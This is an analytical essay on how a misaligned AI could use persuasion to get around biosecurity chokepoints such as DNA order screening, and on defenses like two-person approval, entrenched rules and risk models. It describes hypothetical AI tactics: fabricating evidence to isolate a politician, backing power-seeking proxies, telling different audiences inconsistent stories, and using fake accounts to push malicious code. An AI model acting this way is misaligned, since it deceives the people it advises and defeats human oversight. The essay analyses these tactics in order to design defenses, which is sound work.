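*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the danger comes from an AI that acts as an adviser and is usually worth believing, rather than from the kind of salesman people often picture. Its example is a politician whose AI is trying to make her stop trusting a longtime human adviser. The AI has been right many times. When she ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells her that the adviser is secretly undermining her, and other evidence seems to support this. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away, a think tank report criticizes his record, and constituents write in to demand things he told her to ignore. She doesn't know that the AI fabricated the report and some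 of the letters. When she asks it for evidence in the adviser's favor, it gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

If an official who defends the budget for DNA screening takes the adviser's place, this becomes the authorizer route. The politician could double-check everything the AI tells her, but she would then work more slowly than rivals who don't. The post claims only that an AI could make her believe slightly crazy things, and says it probably couldn't convince anyone that 1+1=3. It also suggests remedies, such as having AIs with conflicting goals check each other and preventing copies of one AI from sharing a large memory across the government. A second AI would help only if its goals favored exposing the first and it was able to do so.

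A commenter objected that politicians have always had biased experts. Technical advisers exaggerate the threats in their own field and let their politics influence their advice, the commenter argued, yet democracies have survived. An AI adviser would become a much bigger problem only if events grew so confusing that leaders had to rely on it for almost everything. The commenter thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this and preferred "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence." The post's author partly agreed, saying the AI might not need to be especially good at persuasion if it had earned enough trust and controlled enough of what leaders read. But the author thought it would differ from human advisers because it could advise many leaders at once and do more of their thinking for them.

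Under the definition used here, the AI is still persuading the politician, since it changes what she does by telling her things. But the objection affects which defenses would work. A course on spotting manipulation would do little for her if her AI has given her honest, excellent advice for a year. She would need a second, independent source of advice, or rules about which decisions she may not leave to an AI.

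An AI could also use people who want power for themselves as proxies. It would help many ambitious politicians, officers or executives, and give more help to those who made progress. Most people who try to seize power fail, and those who succeed usually need a crisis. Lenin made little progress for years until the First World War created an opportunity. An AI could support many candidates while waiting for a crisis, which no single human plotter can do. A successful proxy would then be an authorizer or a holder himself, in control of ministries, soldiers and laboratories.

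There are good reasons to doubt this plan. Ambitious people have rivals, who may have AI too, and societies push back against a takeover once they notice one. Even dictators have to bargain with those around them. Evidence that AI can shift the average opinion of a large audience also doesn't show that it can get one general to do one specific thing. The plan is more plausible if the AI finds people who already want what it needs them to want, because it then mostly has to help them rather than change their minds.

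### The case for dedicated defenses

The arguments above are mostly about how chokepoints fail, but the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argues more directly for working on defenses against persuasion. In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026), he defines cognitive security as people's ability to keep control of their own beliefs and actions, and argues that AI is already weakening it. The best language models are about as persuasive as humans on political issues, and further training makes them more so. Some people, including some with no history of mental illness, have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots.

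Steinhardt's example from the engineering firm Arup is closest to the operator route. Scammers used live deepfake video to pose as the chief financial officer and other staff on a call, and an employee sent them $25.6 million in 15 transfers. The employee was authorized to send money, so the scammers only had to convince him that the order was real. Humans ran this fraud, and deceiving someone for a day is easier than turning him against his employer. But the fraud didn't depend on an unusually gullible victim, since Steinhardt describes the employee as a typical finance professional.

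He wants researchers to measure how AI affects people's minds, immediately and over months, using simulated people for quick tests and large studies of real people to check the results. He also wants independent evaluation of AI systems, more openness about what companies train them to do, and clearer liability when they cause harm. *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, a 2026 paper, similarly argues that AI developers should make cognitive security a priority, and describes existing research as ad hoc and fragmented.

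One reader of Steinhardt's post doubted that either the simulations or the large human studies were feasible. Others worried that a simulation good enough to show how AI manipulates people would also help someone who wanted to manipulate them. One reply was that a company with millions of users can already experiment on them, so simulations would mainly help outside evaluators, who have no users of their own. Researchers can also study long-term effects without exposing anyone to a dangerous chatbot. They could pay a random group to stop using chatbots, as economists once paid people to stop using Facebook, and compare them with people who carried on. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can ethically test defenses against persuasion, though such a study would measure the effects of ordinary chatbots, not of one trying to recruit accomplices.

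Steinhardt's most practical argument is political. He writes that child safety advocates were the main group that blocked a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the United States, and he expects them to support independent evaluations too. He believes the institutions needed to protect children from AI are often also the ones needed against more extreme dangers. That seems right for evaluation, because an organization that can measure whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it could study whether an AI does the same to officials. It seems less true of liability law, since a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late. He also doesn't compare the cost of these institutions with the cost of better chokepoints, so his argument gives more support for having persuasion defenses than for putting them first.

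### Ordinary trust and extraordinary persuasion

The three routes may not require an AI with almost magical powers of speech. In an appendix, *AI 2027* leaves open whether even a superintelligent AI could talk a typical person into betraying their country, so its story doesn't require anyone to do so. Agent-5 uses ordinary lobbying and office politics. The committee that gives it more freedom had decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and China is close behind. According to the appendix, the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Alex Kastner, who wrote a related scenario about a company's chief executive taking power, sets the bar higher. He imagined an AI with superhuman political skill, but tentatively thinks the skill of the best human politicians might be enough if the AI also knew what everyone involved wanted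 and knew.

How much persuasion a route takes seems to depend mainly on whether the person can believe that they are doing their job properly:

| Person | What ordinary trust or deception might achieve | What would take extraordinary persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| DNA reviewer (operator) | Accepting a false but plausible account of a customer's research | Knowingly sending a pathogen to people who plan to release it |
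| Minister (authorizer) | Cutting the budget of a control that already has critics | Abolishing a control that she believes is preventing a pandemic |
| Head of an AI company (holder) | Giving more chips to an AI that has done excellent work | Giving more chips to an AI that he knows is trying to escape his control |

The reviewer is the hardest to fool this way, because the software has already flagged the sequence as dangerous and her job is to be suspicious of it. The minister has less reason for suspicion, and people with honest motives may be urging her to make the same cut. The head of the company has the least reason, since his investors expect him to give a productive system more resources. So the holder route, which chokepoints do least to block, also needs the least persuasive skill.

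For persuasion to get around physical chokepoints, the AI must be so useful that leaders want to rely on it, and it must hide its aims for months or years while they watch it work. Someone must then let it run factories or weapons, which is a much bigger step than taking its advice. In *AI 2027*, an arms race leads the characters to take that step. Without one, a government might listen to an AI every day and still keep people in charge of its laboratories and its army. Researchers who study this area disagree about such judgments. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight of them which of several ways of persuading staff at AI companies was riskiest. The answers were very mixed because the researchers disagreed about how effective AI persuasion would be in each setting.

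The holder route is also a problem for supporters of persuasion defenses. If leaders trust an AI because it has earned their trust, labels on chatbots and lessons in spotting propaganda will not change their minds. Kokotajlo proposes preventing the most powerful AIs from being misaligned, with international coordination to govern how companies develop them. Buterin's loyal AI for decision makers is a persuasion defense that could work here, but only if someone outside the leading company can build it and the officials who most need a second opinion still ask for one.

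## The case for protecting the chokepoints rather than the public

Buterin's focus on officials and key staff suggests a position between the two views described so far. If persuasion can weaken a chokepoint only through a limited number of people and rules, a society could protect those and leave the public's beliefs alone.

Protecting the chokepoints would be cheaper than protecting the public. Suppose that each of the roughly 200 companies selling gene-length DNA employs 20 people who review orders or customers, and that another 1,000 officials and executives set the rules. Spending $1,000 a year on each of these 5,000 people would cost $5 million, which is only two cents for each of 250 million American adults. A narrow defense is also easier to justify. A company is entitled to decide how its reviewers deal with customers, but many citizens would resent a government that tried to shape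 what they find convincing, even with good intentions.

Levy and colleagues come close to this position. They study how an AI might persuade the staff and leaders of AI companies, and leave mass persuasion to social scientists. But they mean this as a division of labor, and think the public matters too, especially over longer periods.

### Protecting operators

With two-person approval, persuading one operator isn't enough. In *Two-Person Control*, a history written for a US weapons laboratory, Pedersen (2017) notes a 1904 recommendation that the bank employee who locks a vault should not know what time a colleague has set on its time lock. A DNA company could have a second reviewer judge each flagged order without seeing the first reviewer's notes or talking to the customer. An AI that had befriended the first reviewer would then have to start again with someone it might not be able to identify,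 although the same story might persuade both.

The second approver also has to be a real person. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Levy and colleagues recount that it used one false account to submit the code and another to endorse it, but the people involved were alert enough to stop it. Requiring two approvers also gives little protection against coercion. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland seized the families of two bank officials who had keys to the same vault, and the officials let the robbers take £26.5 million.

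Nuclear forces have accepted the burden of working in pairs, but most biologists haven't. According to Pedersen, a 2009 Defense Department task force thought the rule might guard against insiders, but also considered it burdensome, expensive and bad for morale because it treats everyone as a suspect. A federal biosecurity board repeatedly declined to make the rule mandatory.

A stricter measure is to take the decision away from the operator. The ordering system could refuse any listed sequence unless the customer's institution already has a permit for that organism, and give the reviewer no way to override it. Even an AI that won the reviewer's complete trust couldn't get the DNA. But the system would also turn away some legitimate customers, such as a diagnostics startup whose case the rules didn't foresee. If the company lets them appeal, an AI will try to persuade whoever hears the appeals.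 Those people could decide from documents alone, without speaking to the customer, but then someone has to check that the documents are genuine.

American controls on radioactive material show how a physical chokepoint can fail. GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes how government investigators in 2007 obtained a genuine license for a company that existed only on paper, then altered it so that the company seemed free to buy unlimited quantities. In a later GAO test with three fictitious companies, the controls stopped two, but the third got a license and arranged several small purchases that together would have been attractive for a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. In 2022, investigators twice used shell companies and forged licenses to obtain material from suppliers, according to Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* (2022).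 A member of Congress then called for independent verification of licenses, as Defense News reported in *Shell companies purchase radioactive materials prompting push for nuclear licensing reform* (2022).

Outside tests like these keep managers from assuming that a check works because nobody has complained. But they don't fix the checks, and the last forged license came fifteen years after the first altered one. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set a target for 90% of DNA suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. They also want attackers to remain unsure which suppliers are lax, so testers couldn't publish a ranking.

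Operators can also keep a log of what they decide and why, for someone outside their team to read. This makes it harder for a compromised reviewer to approve one bad order after another. It can also expose an AI that tells different people different things. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes a model that subtly discredits safety objections when it talks to executives, while appearing compliant to safety engineers. Someone who could read both sets of conversations might notice the discrepancy even if neither group did.

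The log should include the evidence behind a decision as well as the conversation about it. Levy and colleagues had AI judges look for manipulation on factual questions. The judges were generally good at finding it when they could see the source documents, and failed when they couldn't.

The right person also has to read the log. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) describe how Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst and Russian spy, could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. They also describe how three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences in 2012 at a Tennessee site that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. The alarms went off, but the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them because a new system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one.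 People would probably also tire of checking a log that flags every second order.

All these measures strengthen the chokepoint itself, and narrow persuasion defenses add a little more. Levy and colleagues suggest training staff to recognize common tactics and rewriting an AI's messages in neutral language before anyone acts on them. This might be enough against an AI that is somewhat more persuasive than a skilled human. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers a much stronger one that could convince most people of anything in a single conversation. Any contact with such an AI would be dangerous, and a company that used it would have to keep information in extremely strict compartments. Training a reviewer would probably do little good against it, but a system that she can't override would still block the order.

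### Protecting authorizers

Automatic refusal lasts only as long as the rule that requires it. In the United States, rules on DNA screening have rested mainly on executive action. President Trump's withdrawal of a 2023 order by President Biden left the status of the resulting screening framework in doubt, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. An AI that wanted a similar withdrawal would have to persuade only the President or the few people he listens to. Repealing a statute usually takes a majority of the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the President's signature. A statute could also cover buyers without federal funding, whom the November 2026 policy leaves out, as NTI points out. But the same voting requirements make a good statute slow to pass, and Congress can leave a law in force without funding it.

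Underfunding can weaken a control without anyone having to argue in public that it is unnecessary. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to staff and budgets have stalled important biosecurity work at the Department of Health and Human Services. A small fee on each DNA order or export license could pay for inspectors, and the funding would continue unless somebody voted to end it. But inspectors who depend on fees may come to think of the suppliers as their customers.

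Parallel rules in several countries help most when a plan has to get past all of them. Suppose five countries each have an independent 10% chance of weakening their rule over the next decade. If a project needs approval from all five, the chance that all of them have weakened their rules is 0.001%. If a buyer can go to any one of them, the chance that at least one has weakened its rule is 41%. A new factory for advanced chips resembles the first case because it needs equipment from several countries, while a DNA order resembles the second because the buyer needs only one supplier.

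Countries without rules make this worse. An international standard for screening DNA orders has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. Rose and colleagues warn that a national mandate may send customers to cheaper foreign suppliers that don't have to screen.

Foreign rules can still strengthen support for a domestic one. The European Union is considering a law that would require everyone who sells synthetic DNA there to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. American suppliers with European customers would then gain less from the repeal of a screening rule at home, and so have less reason to lobby for it.

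A government can also give an industry a stake in keeping the rule. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) use the example of Social Security, the US public pension program. No legal barrier protects it from repeal, but it created and mobilized its own defenders. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, saying that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the program.

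DNA screening has the beginnings of an industry group with a stake in regulation. Companies that screen find it harder to compete on price with those that don't, so they gain from a law that makes everyone do it. Firms that sell screening software would gain even more. Mehta and Hopkins see a risk that large suppliers will benefit from the rules at the expense of smaller ones. It is hard to give chip makers a similar stake in export controls, which mainly lose them money by reducing their sales. American software companies made a similar complaint about encryption controls in the 1990s.

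### Who controls the list

Automation doesn't remove the need to trust people. If software refuses every listed sequence, security depends less on the reviewers and more on the people who maintain the list. A reviewer who has been persuaded can let orders through at her own company, but deleting one entry from a shared list could let that sequence through at every company that uses it. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that such lists may quickly become obsolete, as AI tools make it easier to design sequences that evade them.

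One argument for protecting the chokepoints is that a dozen people who maintain a list of dangerous sequences are easier to guard than thousands of reviewers. An agency could let one official add a sequence immediately, but require two officials and a waiting period to remove one. This would make deletions difficult, but it wouldn't stop an AI that advises the agency from never mentioning a new danger. Someone outside the agency, with different advisers, would have to look for missing entries.

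### Entrenchment and democratic revision

Making a rule hard for an AI to weaken also makes it hard for people to correct. Suppose a list of restricted sequences includes some that vaccine researchers need every week and that turn out to be useless to an attacker. The researchers have a right to campaign for a looser rule, and a democracy should be able to give them one.

Political and legal theorists discuss this problem as entrenchment, which Levinson and Sachs define broadly as making political change harder than it otherwise would or should be. The most direct form is a law that forbids its own repeal or requires a supermajority for it. American legal tradition has long denied legislatures the power to pass such laws. William Blackstone, an 18th-century English jurist quoted by FindLaw, reasoned that every parliament has the same authority, so an earlier one can't outrank a later one.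 The law professors McGinnis and Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), add the more practical reason that a law binding later legislatures would work like part of the Constitution without having gone through the amendment procedure. Other scholars find these reasons weak and would let legislatures bind their successors, within constitutional limits.

Lesser obstacles are harder to classify. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) considers rules that require hearings, approval by several committees, or a supermajority at certain stages, and rules that limit when legislators can take up a bill. Even people who oppose entrenchment accept some of these rules.

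By these standards, putting a control into an ordinary statute is acceptable, because the next Congress can repeal it just as this one passed it. A rule that officials must give 90 days' notice and hold a public hearing before they relax a control is probably acceptable too. It would slow down a minister whom an AI had persuaded, but it wouldn't stop a determined majority. Requiring a two-thirds vote in Congress to loosen screening would go too far.

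Secure funding and industry support are more awkward. Levinson and Sachs call such methods functional entrenchment, and argue that they can constrain a later majority as effectively as a formal barrier, although they are mostly free of legal limits. One of their examples is a 2011 Wisconsin law in which Republicans weakened public-sector unions, which tended to support Democrats, but exempted those that had endorsed the Republican governor. Contracts can have a similar effect, as Serkin explains in *Public Entrenchment through Private Law*. For example, a ten-year agreement with a screening company could outlast the officials who signed it. A fee that pays for DNA inspectors is much more benign than the Wisconsin law, but would also make it harder for a later majority to change course. Defenders of such a fee therefore have to show that its benefits justify this constraint, not just that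 it is legal.

They could reduce the drawbacks by making the rule slow to change but certain to be reviewed. For example, an independent panel could publish evidence every five years on the orders that screening stopped, the research it delayed and the test orders it missed, and the legislature would have to debate the findings. The rule should stay in force unless legislators vote to change it. If it expired automatically, an AI would only have to persuade enough of them to do nothing.

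### Officials who answer to voters

A senator might see through every manipulative message an AI sends her and still lose her seat to someone who promises to abolish the control. She might also stop supporting the control because she fears losing. Protecting elected officials may therefore fail if an AI can persuade enough of their voters.

Hardly anyone votes on DNA screening, so an AI would probably struggle to turn an election on it. But voters who don't care about the control won't defend it either, and a small, well-organized lobby may be enough to weaken it. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's theory that certain ordinary statutes become entrenched through successful social movements. If this is how a control can become most secure, its best protection depends on the public's beliefs, so those beliefs need defending against AI persuasion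 too.

A government could give control of the chokepoints to an independent agency, as many have done with monetary policy. This would shield decisions about them from public opinion, whether the public had been manipulated or was well informed. The agency's leaders would then become the targets of persuasion.

A less drastic measure would protect the route by which public opinion reaches officials. The politician in the earlier example received letters that her AI had fabricated. If her office had confirmed that each writer was a real constituent, it would have caught the fakes without trying to change what any voter believed. Such checks are still a persuasion defense, though a narrow one, because they don't help when the letters come from real people whom an AI has misled.

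On the middle view, therefore, some defenses against persuasion are still needed even with good chokepoints. Broad defenses could still be a lower priority, provided that controls at the chokepoints don't depend much on what voters think.

### Telling persuasion from manipulation

To protect a control such as screening from manipulation, officials need some way to recognize an honest campaign to relax it. Otherwise, they might assume that an AI has manipulated every critic and dismiss them all, including those who are right.

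Imagine a group of biologists publishes figures showing that screening delayed 3,000 harmless orders last year. They ask the government to exempt sequences shorter than 200 nucleotides, and they use an AI to draft their leaflet. This is ordinary politics, since readers know who is asking, can check the figures and can hear from opponents. Now imagine an AI sends legislators the same figures in letters from 10,000 scientists who don't exist. The figures are still accurate, but the letters mislead legislators about who wants the change and how many people support it.

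Levy and colleagues separate questions of fact from questions of attitude in their plans for testing AI systems. A tester can count how often an AI argues against the correct answer to a factual question, but a question of attitude may have no correct answer. Whether screening costs too much is partly a question of attitude, so a fair test would look at how people campaign as well as what they conclude. It might check whether they hid who they were, invented supporters, told different audiences incompatible stories or withheld evidence that would have changed people's minds. People who campaign to keep screening should have to pass the same test, because they can exaggerate too.

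The hardest case is a misaligned AI that argues openly and accurately for a looser rule because the change would help it. The AI's motive is a good reason to examine the proposal closely, but the argument could still be correct, and biologists who agree with it have done nothing wrong. An official would have to judge the proposal by what it would let an attacker do, and would need advice on that from someone who doesn't rely on the same AI.

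## Whether the two defenses fail independently

The three views differ mainly on whether an AI that can recruit attackers can also weaken the chokepoint meant to stop them. A small model shows how much this question matters. Its inputs are all invented, so its comparisons are more informative than its totals.

### Multiplying two chances

Let p be the chance that an AI persuades some group to attempt an attack, and q the chance that the chokepoint fails to stop that group. If every group that gets through succeeds, the risk of catastrophe is

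p × q.

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.01, the risk is 2 in 1,000. As in the earlier example with 20 groups, a persuasion defense removes very little risk when q is tiny.

But q may not stay tiny once an AI is persuading people. Suppose the AI also has a chance c of disabling the chokepoint, perhaps by winning over a reviewer or getting a rule withdrawn. Write q₀ for the chance that a working chokepoint misses the group. The group gets through if the chokepoint is disabled, or if it works and misses them, so

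q = q₀ + (1 − q₀)c.

With q₀ = 0.01 and c = 0.05, q rises to 0.0595 and the risk to about 0.012, six times what it was. The value of each improvement changes too:

| Improvement | Risk if c = 0 | Risk if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0020 | 0.0119 |
| Screening misses a tenth as many | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |
| Chance of a willing group halves | 0.0010 | 0.0060 |
| Chance of disabling the chokepoint halves | 0.0020 | 0.0070 |

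Making screening ten times better cuts the risk by 90% if nobody can disable the chokepoint, but by only about 14% if there is a 5% chance that someone does (c = 0.05). At that value of c, even perfect screening would cut the risk by 16%, while halving c to 0.025 would cut it by about 42%.

The better the screening, the smaller c has to be before a defender can ignore it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone persuades a company's reviewers to approve a dangerous order. The company has little reason to worry about this if its software misses 1 dangerous order in 100, but if the software misses only 1 in 100,000, persuasion should worry it more than software errors.

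The table also supports the middle view. Halving p helps slightly more than halving c, but it could require protecting the whole public. If protecting a few thousand people in key posts would halve c, it would bring most of the benefit with much less effort.

The risk could be higher than the table shows, because p and c probably rise together. Nobody knows how persuasive a future AI will be. Suppose it is equally likely to be weak, with p = 0.02 and c = 0.001, or strong, with p = 0.38 and c = 0.099. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.05, but the risk is now about 0.021 instead of 0.012. Nearly all of that risk comes from the strong AI, which is good at both recruiting attackers and disabling the chokepoint. Estimating p and c separately and multiplying their averages would miss this increase.

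### Harm that needs no screened input

Some routes never meet the chokepoint, such as the one through a laboratory that already holds a virus. Call the chance of catastrophe by such routes h. When both chances are small, the total risk is roughly

p × q + h.

If h is 0.01 and c is 0.05, the total is about 0.022, and making screening ten times better reduces it by only 8%.

A persuasion defense reduces h only to the extent that these routes depend on persuasion it can block, and it may do little against an AI that has earned its users' trust. A large h is therefore a reason to consider defenses besides chokepoints, though persuasion defenses are not always the right choice.

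### Common-cause failure

Engineers have long had the same problem with machines. Suppose a nuclear plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But the same crew may have fitted the same kind of faulty seal to both, which would make them more likely to fail together. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one cause disables two or more safeguards. The NRC, which regulates US nuclear plants, says analysts group components that are likely to fail together, usually because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

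One standard way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model, which Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, list among the methods for handling shared designs and maintenance. The factor β is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its partner. If each pump fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is approximately

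βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If Q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the chance that both pumps fail is about 0.0011, eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. A third identical pump would barely help, since a shared cause would probably disable it too.

A shared list of dangerous sequences could be a common cause of this kind for DNA suppliers. But the NRC notes that uncertainty about which components to group together can make common-cause failure look more likely than it is. Suppliers in different countries, with different software and managers, may share fewer weaknesses than one would expect from companies in the same business.

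In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply this reasoning to methods for keeping AI systems safe. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail, the risk is one in ten billion when they fail independently and 10% when they always fail together. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favor a method that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often.

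By that reasoning, a mediocre persuasion defense could still be a useful addition to a good chokepoint, as long as the two have different weaknesses. But they might share one. For example, a DNA company could use the same AI model to vet customers and to warn its reviewers about manipulation. A misaligned AI that learned to fool that model would then get past both defenses.

### Two approvers at a hundred sites

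An attacker often needs only one site to fail. Suppose 100 laboratories hold a dangerous virus, and each has an independent 1% chance that an AI persuades someone there to hand it over. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that every laboratory requires two people to approve a transfer, and that the AI has an independent 1% chance of persuading each of them. Each laboratory's risk falls to 1 in 10,000, and the risk across all 100 falls to 1%. But if the second person copies the first person's decision half the time and otherwise refuses, the overall risk is 39%, so the two-person rule loses most of its benefit even though every laboratory still follows it.

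Analysts of nuclear accidents have a formula for this problem. It comes from a 1983 handbook for a method called THERP, which sets out five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five levels fit one equation. If k is the chance that the second action fails on its own, and a is the degree of dependence, the chance that it fails after the first has failed is

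a + (1 − a)k.

This is the earlier formula for q with different letters. The 5% chosen for c is the same figure that the handbook uses for "low" dependence. For the 100 laboratories, with k = 1%, the five levels give:

| Dependence | Degree (a) | Chance the second approver gives in after the first has | Chance of a breach at one or more sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Low | 5% | 6% | 6% |
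| Moderate | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| High | 50% | about 50% | 40% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 63% |

High dependence gives 40% instead of 39% because an approver who doesn't follow her colleague might still give in for her own reasons.

Yang and Park report that the handbook's percentages had no documented basis, and that the handbook itself recommended revising them once there were data. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park began to estimate them from experiments in which students started up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. These results are weak evidence about a pair of DNA reviewers, because the same student performed both actions, each pair had at most 16 trials, and every listed pair included at least one double failure, which pushes the estimates up.

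The method itself would work for reviewers. Suppose testers have an AI try to talk pairs of reviewers into approving harmless orders that they should refuse. The first reviewer gives in 50 times, and in 14 of those cases the second does too. If the second reviewer gives in 4% of the time when working alone, independence would predict only two double failures. The degree of dependence is

(14 − 50 × 0.04) / (50 × 0.96) = 25%.

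The company could then change what the second reviewer sees, repeat the test and find out whether the figure falls.

According to Whaley and Kelly, when one person repeats another's error, the cause is usually a shared misunderstanding. An operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button by accident is no more likely to get the next action wrong, whereas one who has misunderstood the situation will probably get later actions wrong too. Persuasion by a misaligned AI is more like the second case, since the AI succeeds by giving someone a false picture that a colleague may come to share. Whaley and Kelly warn that even different crews working far apart in time may not be independent if their organization has a common outlook.

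New information can break the pattern if it is strong enough. In one of Whaley and Kelly's examples, operators might disbelieve instruments showing that a reactor is losing coolant. But as the coolant level falls, pumps malfunction and alarms go off, which should make the operators reconsider in time to add water. A second DNA reviewer therefore needs different evidence as well as a separate office. She could call the university's biosafety officer, using a number she found herself, instead of rereading the customer's letter.

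Double checks in hospitals can fall far short of the independence the rules require. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to children. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a research review, reports that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but that only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most of the others, something the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

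Real independence isn't a complete answer either. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomized trial using simulated cases, found that independent double checks helped experienced nurses catch more errors but didn't help early-career nurses. The checks also took about five extra minutes for each set of medicines and were prone to social loafing, in which people try less hard because they share a task. The nurses were looking for honest mistakes, whereas an AI that knew a second reviewer was coming could prepare a story to persuade her too.

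More staff can even add risk if any one of them can cause a breach alone. If each guard at a site has a 0.1% chance of helping an attacker, the chance that at least one will is about 1% with 10 guards and 5% with 50. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned more broadly that adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could increase the danger they were meant to reduce. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's argument was a reason to think carefully about numbers, but that it didn't show more guards would bring no substantial benefit. For a DNA company, a second reviewer reduces risk if both must approve an order, and may increase it if either can approve it alone.

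### Keeping a control for twenty years

A chokepoint that works today may not exist when an AI tries to get past it. If a country has a 3% chance each year of losing a chokepoint, the chance that the chokepoint survives 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. If AI persuasion doubles the yearly chance of loss to 6%, the chance of survival falls to 29%.

Governments sometimes restore a control they have lost. If a missing control had a 20% chance of returning each year, in the long run it would be absent about 13% of the time at the lower rate of loss and 23% at the higher one. Both figures are far larger than the 1% of groups that the control misses while it is in force, so keeping it in force matters more than closing that 1% gap.

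Only part of this supports persuasion defenses. The first 3% comes from causes that would exist without AI, such as budget cuts or a change of government, and the persuasion defense can remove only what the AI adds. But a lost control no longer stops anyone, so an AI that helped to repeal one would also increase the danger from terrorists it had never contacted.

A constant yearly rate is a simplification, because a control might become safer with age as companies build their businesses around it, or more vulnerable as people forget the disaster that led to it. Earlier controls can give a rough idea of the rate, though none of them faced persuasive AI.

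### Which numbers evidence could supply

The easiest quantity to measure is q₀, which can be measured with test orders. The chance that an AI could disable a chokepoint is harder to measure. Tests on reviewers and past insider cases give some evidence about whether it could do so through operators, and past repeals give some evidence about whether it could do so through authorizers. For p, experiments can measure whether an AI changes opinions or raises donations, but not whether it can recruit attackers. The hardest to measure is h, because there is no track record of leaders trusting a misaligned AI with laboratories or armies.

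Defenders may therefore concentrate on q₀ because they can show progress there. But even a rough estimate of c, good enough to tell 0.1% from 5%, would do more to settle the dispute than another decimal place of accuracy in screening software.

### An opponent that chooses

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists, unlike machine parts, gather information and compare options before they act. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* similarly concludes that event trees, which assign probabilities to each step of a possible attack, are not enough on their own. Multiplying p by q is a simple version of this method. However, Rios and Rios Insua cite work by Ezell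 and colleagues that defends event trees for estimating terrorism risks.

The objection matters here because a misaligned AI could adapt to improvements in the defenses. Suppose it can try only one method, either slipping an order past working software, which has a 1% chance of success, or disabling the check, which has a 5% chance. It will choose to disable the check, so better software won't reduce the risk. Brown and Cox add that estimates of what an attacker will do can become wrong if the attacker uses them. If an agency decided that one supplier was an unlikely target and inspected it less, an AI that learned of the decision would have a good reason to target that supplier.

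Differences between sites matter for the same reason. Suppose 99 laboratories each have a 0.5% chance of failing and one has a 50% chance. The average is still about 1%, and an AI that tries every laboratory has a 70% chance of success, not much more than the 63% it would have if each laboratory had a 1% chance of failing. But if it can try only once, choosing the weakest laboratory gives it a 50% chance instead of 1%. Defenders would do better to find and fix that laboratory than to make small improvements at all 100.

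The arithmetic can also make defenders look weaker than they are. The 63% figure assumes that nothing stops an AI from approaching all 100 laboratories. If it tries them one at a time, and each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the plan and ending it, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%. A worker who refuses a strange request and reports it therefore protects the other 99 laboratories as well as her own. An AI that foresaw this could approach all of them on the same day, before anyone had time to act on the first report.

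## Whether the people who run chokepoints can be recruited

A reviewer of DNA orders might approve a dangerous one because she believes a false story about the customer, because she has come to share the customer's cause, or because someone has paid or threatened her. A defense against one of these can be useless against another, though writers on insider threats often treat them as one problem.

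A deceived reviewer thinks she is doing her job, so she isn't hiding anything a colleague might notice. She isn't an insider as defined here, because she doesn't knowingly misuse her access, and most insider statistics leave her out. A reviewer who has been converted to the cause knows what she is approving and wants it to happen. One who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat also knows, but would probably stop if the money or the threat went away. Only deception and conversion count as persuasion, although an AI with money or stolen secrets could also try bribery or coercion.

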